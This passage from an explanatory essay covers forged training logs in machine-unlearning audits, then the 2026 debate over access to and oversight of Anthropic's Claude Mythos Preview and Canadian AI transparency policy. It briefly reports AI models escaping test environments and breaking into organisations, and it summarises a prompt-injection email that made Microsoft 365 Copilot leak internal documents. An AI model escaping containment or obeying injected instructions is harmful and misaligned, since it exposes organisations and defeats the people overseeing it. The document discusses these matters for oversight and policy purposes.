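A dishonest company can exploit this. Suppose a regulator demands a training log with the checkpoints and the batch used at each step, then repeats the steps to check that they produce the recorded results. The company can keep its old model and checkpoints but replace every logged batch containing the deleted record with a lookalike batch that doesn't contain it. The log then describes a training run that never used the record. Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that reads handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000, the forged steps produced parameters within about 0.000001 of the real ones.

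Others doubt that a forged training log would fool a careful regulator. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that forged steps leave errors that are often several orders of magnitude larger than the normal variation between repeated runs, so existing forgeries are easy to detect. Thudi and colleagues had expected an arms race between forgers and checkers. The finding makes training logs more useful as evidence, but only to a regulator who has the whole log and can repeat the computation accurately. Somebody with only the finished parameters still can't tell whether the model was trained on the deleted data, because the same parameters could have come from training with or without it.

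Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only auditable claim a company can make is that it ran a particular procedure. They suggest that a regulator could afford to check this, though most individuals could not.

### Whether attestation would help

Bourtoule and colleagues assumed that the company was honest. They suggested that it could raise confidence by publishing its code, which the authorities could then audit. This would show that the procedure deletes records when someone runs it, but not that anyone had run it.

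Attestation, the hardware's signed statement of which program it is running, could fill much of that gap. Lie is not on record as proposing this, so the link to his hardware research is an inference, but other researchers have built such a system. *Proof of Unlearning* (2022) describes a prototype that runs SISA-style training inside Intel's trusted execution environment. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) explains that one layer of such a scheme tracks which of the smaller models each record affected, and another proves that the retraining and later predictions were done correctly.

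A signature on the program is not enough. The company could run the right program on a dataset that contains a second copy of the record, so the hardware would also have to sign a fingerprint of the data. The program should probably also select the batches. Thudi and colleagues warned that a company could forge the batches and still prove that it computed correctly with them. No signature can show that the company hasn't kept the old model on another machine.

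Physical attacks on this hardware are a more serious problem here than for a cloud customer, because a company that trains on its own machines would control physical access to them while also being the party under suspicion. A regulator might reasonably require the company to do the work in someone else's data centre.

Cryptographers offer an alternative that doesn't depend on a secret inside a chip. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) applies verifiable computation to training and deletion, and *zkUnlearner* (2025) adds defences against two known ways of forging batches. Papernot argues more broadly that researchers need to design learning algorithms and cryptographic protocols together if regulators are to verify AI systems at scale. SISA is a good starting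 point because an auditor who knows a record was in only one shard has to check only that shard's retraining.

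## Who should check powerful AI: Claude Mythos Preview and Canadian policy

A regulator can check only what a company lets it see. In April 2026, Lie and Bruce Schneier, a security expert who lectures at the Harvard Kennedy School, wrote an op-ed about Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful model that outsiders could barely examine. The Canadian newspaper The Globe and Mail published it on 14 April as *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, according to Schneier's *Essays Tagged "Globe and Mail"*. The institute republished it as *The Mythos Question* (Lie and Schneier, 2026), and Schneier posted it on his blog as *Mythos and Cybersecurity*.

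### What Anthropic announced

A week earlier, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that is very good at finding software vulnerabilities and writing programs that exploit them. Anthropic decided that the model was too dangerous to release to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple, Amazon Web Services and the security company CrowdStrike, so that they could fix their own software before attackers had a comparable tool.

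In the published examples, Mythos found a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. It turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 working attacks, compared with two for Anthropic's previous best model. In another of the company's tests, it took control of ten fully patched programs, which would let an attacker choose the instructions those programs ran next.

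The model's ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy; Anthropic had not trained it specifically for these tasks. This is a good example of the unplanned behaviour that Lie gave as his reason for bringing security methods into AI safety. The same improvements made the model better at both fixing and exploiting flaws, so Anthropic could not release one ability without the other.

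### The case against leaving it to Anthropic

Lie and Schneier wrote that Anthropic seemed to be trying to act responsibly, and that security researchers have long urged this kind of careful disclosure. But they objected to unequal protection, missing information and the lack of any outside say in the decision.

They argued that language models work best on material that resembles their training data, which for code means popular open-source projects, major browsers and the Linux kernel. Anthropic's partners make much of this software and can patch it early. Medical devices, industrial control systems and regional banks run on code that is much rarer in the model's training data, and Anthropic's engineers lack the specialist knowledge to make up for the gap. An attacker who knows how an insulin pump works could supply that knowledge.

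But attackers can't use Mythos on an insulin pump if Anthropic denies them access, so the argument also depends on attackers soon having something about as good. Lie and Schneier gave reasons to expect that. OpenAI was withholding its own model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, on similar grounds, and the security company Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's examples with smaller, cheaper models that were already public. If Lie and Schneier were right, restricting Mythos only gained some time, and it mattered a great deal who could use that time.

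It also matters whether anyone can fix the flaws researchers find. In an essay reprinted in Schneier's newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, Schneier and Barath Raghavan wrote that flaws in industrial equipment and connected appliances are often easy to find even without powerful AI, but hard or impossible to patch (Schneier, 2026). They advised putting such machines behind strict firewalls, which doesn't require Mythos. Wider access to Mythos would therefore probably help most with specialist software that somebody still maintains, such as a hospital's records system.

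The more precise complaint is about missing information. Anthropic reported that security contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings in 89% of 198 cases. That shows how well Mythos rates the flaws that people reviewed, but not how often it reports flaws that don't exist. Suppose it finds 200 real flaws in a program. Anthropic could publish the same 200 successes whether the model produced 250 reports or 20,000. A small team could check 250, but with 20,000, someone would have to discard 99 false alarms for every real flaw, which would make the model both less useful and less dangerous.

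There was good reason to ask, because Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that tried Mythos Preview, found that AI models asked to look for bugs will report some even when the code has none, and that doubtful findings vastly outnumber solid ones. Mythos was clearly better than other models, particularly at combining several flaws into a working demonstration of an attack. False alarms are less of a problem with such a demonstration because it shows that the flaws are real.

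Firefox's developers soon provided stronger evidence. Version 150 of the browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had found, compared with 22 from a previous round with Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Calculating a false-alarm rate would also require knowing how many reports were rejected. Still, Lie and Schneier had compared Anthropic's examples to a highlight reel, and for browsers, at least, those examples now look fairly representative.

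Lie summarized their conclusion on his laboratory's website: "decisions with global security implications shouldn't rest with any single company." This conclusion rests on a point about authority, separate from the complaints about access and information, because Anthropic could have published every figure and invited 500 partners and still have been deciding alone. Anthropic has limited staff, money and expertise, so it will miss things, and if it misses a flaw in a power grid, the people harmed will have had no say in its decisions.

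Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* similarly argues that no regulator had the authority to demand that Anthropic hold the model back, and that no government could have stopped the company from releasing it. This lack of authority is the most convincing part of the case, because it is a problem even if Anthropic chose well.

### The remedies and the risk of wider access

Lie and Schneier expected regulation eventually, but thought it would be hard to get right and need long consultation. In the meantime, they wanted companies to share far more information, which they said "doesn't necessarily mean making powerful models like Claude Mythos widely available." They asked for mandatory disclosure of overall performance figures, internationally coordinated frameworks for independent audits, and funded access for researchers in universities and civil society.

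These measures carry very different risks. A published false-alarm rate gives an attacker almost nothing, and an audit gives only a small team access to the model. Researcher access is riskier because a specialist who uses Mythos to find a flaw in a pacemaker has a way to attack pacemakers until the manufacturer fixes the flaw, and so does anyone who breaks into the specialist's laptop.

Anthropic's caution makes sense because attackers can move faster than defenders. An attacker can use a new exploit the same day, while a defender has to write a fix, test it and get people to install it. Anthropic acknowledged that most security tools have helped defenders more than attackers. People also worried about early fuzzers, programs that feed software large amounts of unusual input to make it fail. That history is encouraging about the long run, but a hospital that needs six months to update its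 equipment is still vulnerable in the meantime.

Lie and Schneier asked for "structured" access but did not specify the structure or discuss how wider access might help attackers. One possible design would use Lie and Austin's idea of a safe sharing site, though Lie did not propose this in the op-ed. A researcher could submit a device's code to Mythos on Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic could send any findings to the manufacturer first. Somebody would still have to decide who counts as a researcher, and if Anthropic did, it would again be deciding alone.

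### What later releases showed

Lie and Schneier had written that there was no reason to believe Mythos was unique, and they were right. Anthropic's lead lasted about five weeks. By 15 May, Schneier's newsletter included an item headed "OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities".

According to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic 'Fable' saga proves*, Anthropic released Fable, a more constrained version of Mythos, in June and shut off access within days because the US government had classified it as a dangerous weapon. Schneier responded that a ban could only delay the problem briefly, because other leading models were at most a few months behind and open-source models less than a year behind. In *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, executives and technical leaders asked US officials to lift the export controls on both models and to assess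 AI risks through an open, scientific process. Fable later returned, and by November Anthropic had a newer public version, Fable 5.2.

A company was no longer deciding alone, but the new arrangement was far from what Lie and Schneier had asked for. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warned that restricted releases and export controls could concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies while doing little about the weak systems that attackers exploit. A hospital in Winnipeg has no more influence over the US government than over Anthropic. Moving the decision to a government doesn't help much if outsiders still can't see the evidence behind it, so the op-ed's demands for disclosure and international coordination matter more than its complaint about private companies.

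### Lie's advisory role and the federal consultation

In March 2025, the Canadian government appointed Lie and David Duvenaud to its new Safe and Secure Artificial Intelligence Advisory Group. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, the group advises the government and the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a federal research body, on AI risks and how to reduce them. Companies have no duty to follow the group's advice.

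The government asked for wider advice in 2026. It ran a public consultation on AI transparency from 23 July to 23 September, and plans to publish a report on the responses, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026). The department's discussion paper, *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*, covers five areas and illustrates each with a case:

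- Identifying AI-generated content. An Ottawa couple lost a significant sum in 2023 after a deepfake video of a well-known person promoted a fraudulent investment.
- Knowing when one is dealing with an AI. In May 2026 "Quinn", texting for a Toronto car dealership, offered a man $27,162.79 for his car. Quinn was a chatbot. The dealership withdrew the offer, and honoured it only after he went to the media.
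- Information about AI systems. In 132 Canadian legal decisions, at least one party had cited a case that didn't exist. The court or tribunal found or inferred that AI had invented it in 96 of them.
- Tracking serious incidents. In January 2025 researchers discovered that an attacker's email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out a company's internal documents. They told the developer privately, and the public learned of the flaw in June, after the fix.
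- Tracking AI agents, which take actions on a user's behalf. The department imagines one that misreads an order for a package of twelve and buys twelve packages.

The op-ed's complaint about missing information falls under the third area. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada acknowledges that much of what developers publish about their systems is self-reported, with limited outside auditing or verification. But the consultation mostly concerns AI that Canadians use or encounter. Very few Canadians could use Mythos Preview, but an attack that used it could harm any of them. A disclosure law that applied only to models offered to Canadian customers could easily have missed Mythos Preview.

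### Three responses to the consultation

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's submission made nine recommendations and argued that the government should treat transparency as "information infrastructure". The phrase suggests shared, permanent arrangements, such as common reporting formats, more than a separate notice on each product. The submission draws on the work of 20 affiliated researchers in fields from computer science to philosophy. The institute's announcement does not name Lie as a contributor, so the recommendations are the institute's position, not evidence of his own views.

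Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, wants a dedicated law. The law proposed in *An AI Transparency Act for Canada* (Geist, 2026) would require AI companies to publish their safety and escalation policies, disclose which works they trained on, and report each year on government and police demands for users' data. An escalation policy sets out when a company will act on a dangerous conversation, for instance by calling the police. Geist took up the issue after a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In The Globe and Mail, Nathan Sanders and Schneier had accused OpenAI of hiding what it knew about the attacker while it lobbied Ottawa for business.

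Geist thinks existing bills are not enough. He expects the government's privacy bill, C-36, to do little to make automated decisions more transparent until at least 2030. Geist (2026) told a parliamentary committee in *Setting Canada's AI Policy Priorities* that disclosing training data is partly meant to let creators seek the removal of their work. A novelist might then learn that a model had trained on her books and ask the company to delete them, but current methods rarely remove anything reliably from a large language model.

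The Canadian Bar Association is more worried about too many notices. According to CBA National's *Advancing AI transparency* (2026), the association wants disclosure when AI materially affects people's ability to trust what they see, not whenever someone uses AI. A reporter who tidies a paragraph with a chatbot would not need a label, but someone who posts a realistic fake video of a flood would. The association also wants incident reporting to fit in with existing rules, so that trivial reports don't hide the serious ones. For AI agents, it wants the law to divide responsibility clearly between the businesses that use them and the platforms that provide them.

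The association's approach suits labels, since people who see too many warnings learn to ignore them all, but it is less useful for Mythos. The association's four key recommendations cover every area of the consultation except information about AI systems, which is where a false-alarm rate would belong. Geist's law reaches further into the companies themselves, but a company can publish a safety policy without following it. Lie's work with Austin on phone apps showed how often practice and policy can differ. Geist's law would work much better with the independent audits that Lie and Schneier want, since an auditor could check whether a company follows its published policy.

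### Open letters and testing before release

In 2026, more than 400 academics from over 30 countries signed an open letter calling for immediate changes to how companies develop, test and deploy AI, to prevent cyber incidents that could threaten critical infrastructure. The Schwartz Reisman Institute reported that its "leadership and affiliates" had joined the call. Lie, the institute's director, may well be among them, but the announcement doesn't name him and his signature is unconfirmed.

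AI companies issued their own letter in August, after AI models escaped from test environments and broke into several organisations. More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, called for a global effort on cyber defence, as Crellin (2026) reported in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* warned that there was limited time to strengthen hospitals, water plants and other public services. Those services do need better security. But the academics asked AI developers to change how they work, while the companies emphasised everyone's defences, which suits the firms whose products are adding to the danger.

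The call closest to Lie and Schneier's came in September, when more than 100 AI experts signed a letter asking for more independent oversight of the most advanced AI companies (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*).

Nicolas Papernot, Lie's co-author on machine unlearning, wants universities to serve as a "transparency bridge" by investigating new models for cybersecurity threats before companies release them. His proposal is more specific than the op-ed, which left open who should get access and when. The timing is especially useful because a university team could measure the false-alarm rate while the company was still deciding, whereas Lie and Schneier could only criticise a decision that Anthropic had already made.

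Universities also have less to gain from a product launch than the company that built the model. But a campus laboratory with early access to a model like Mythos would be an obvious target for thieves, and academics are not always independent of the companies, as Duvenaud and Grosse's work with Anthropic shows. Those ties don't make them biased and may well make them better testers, but a public scheme would need rules on which ties are acceptable, and money that doesn't come from the company whose model is being tested. One possible source is the $50 million the federal government is investing to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute.
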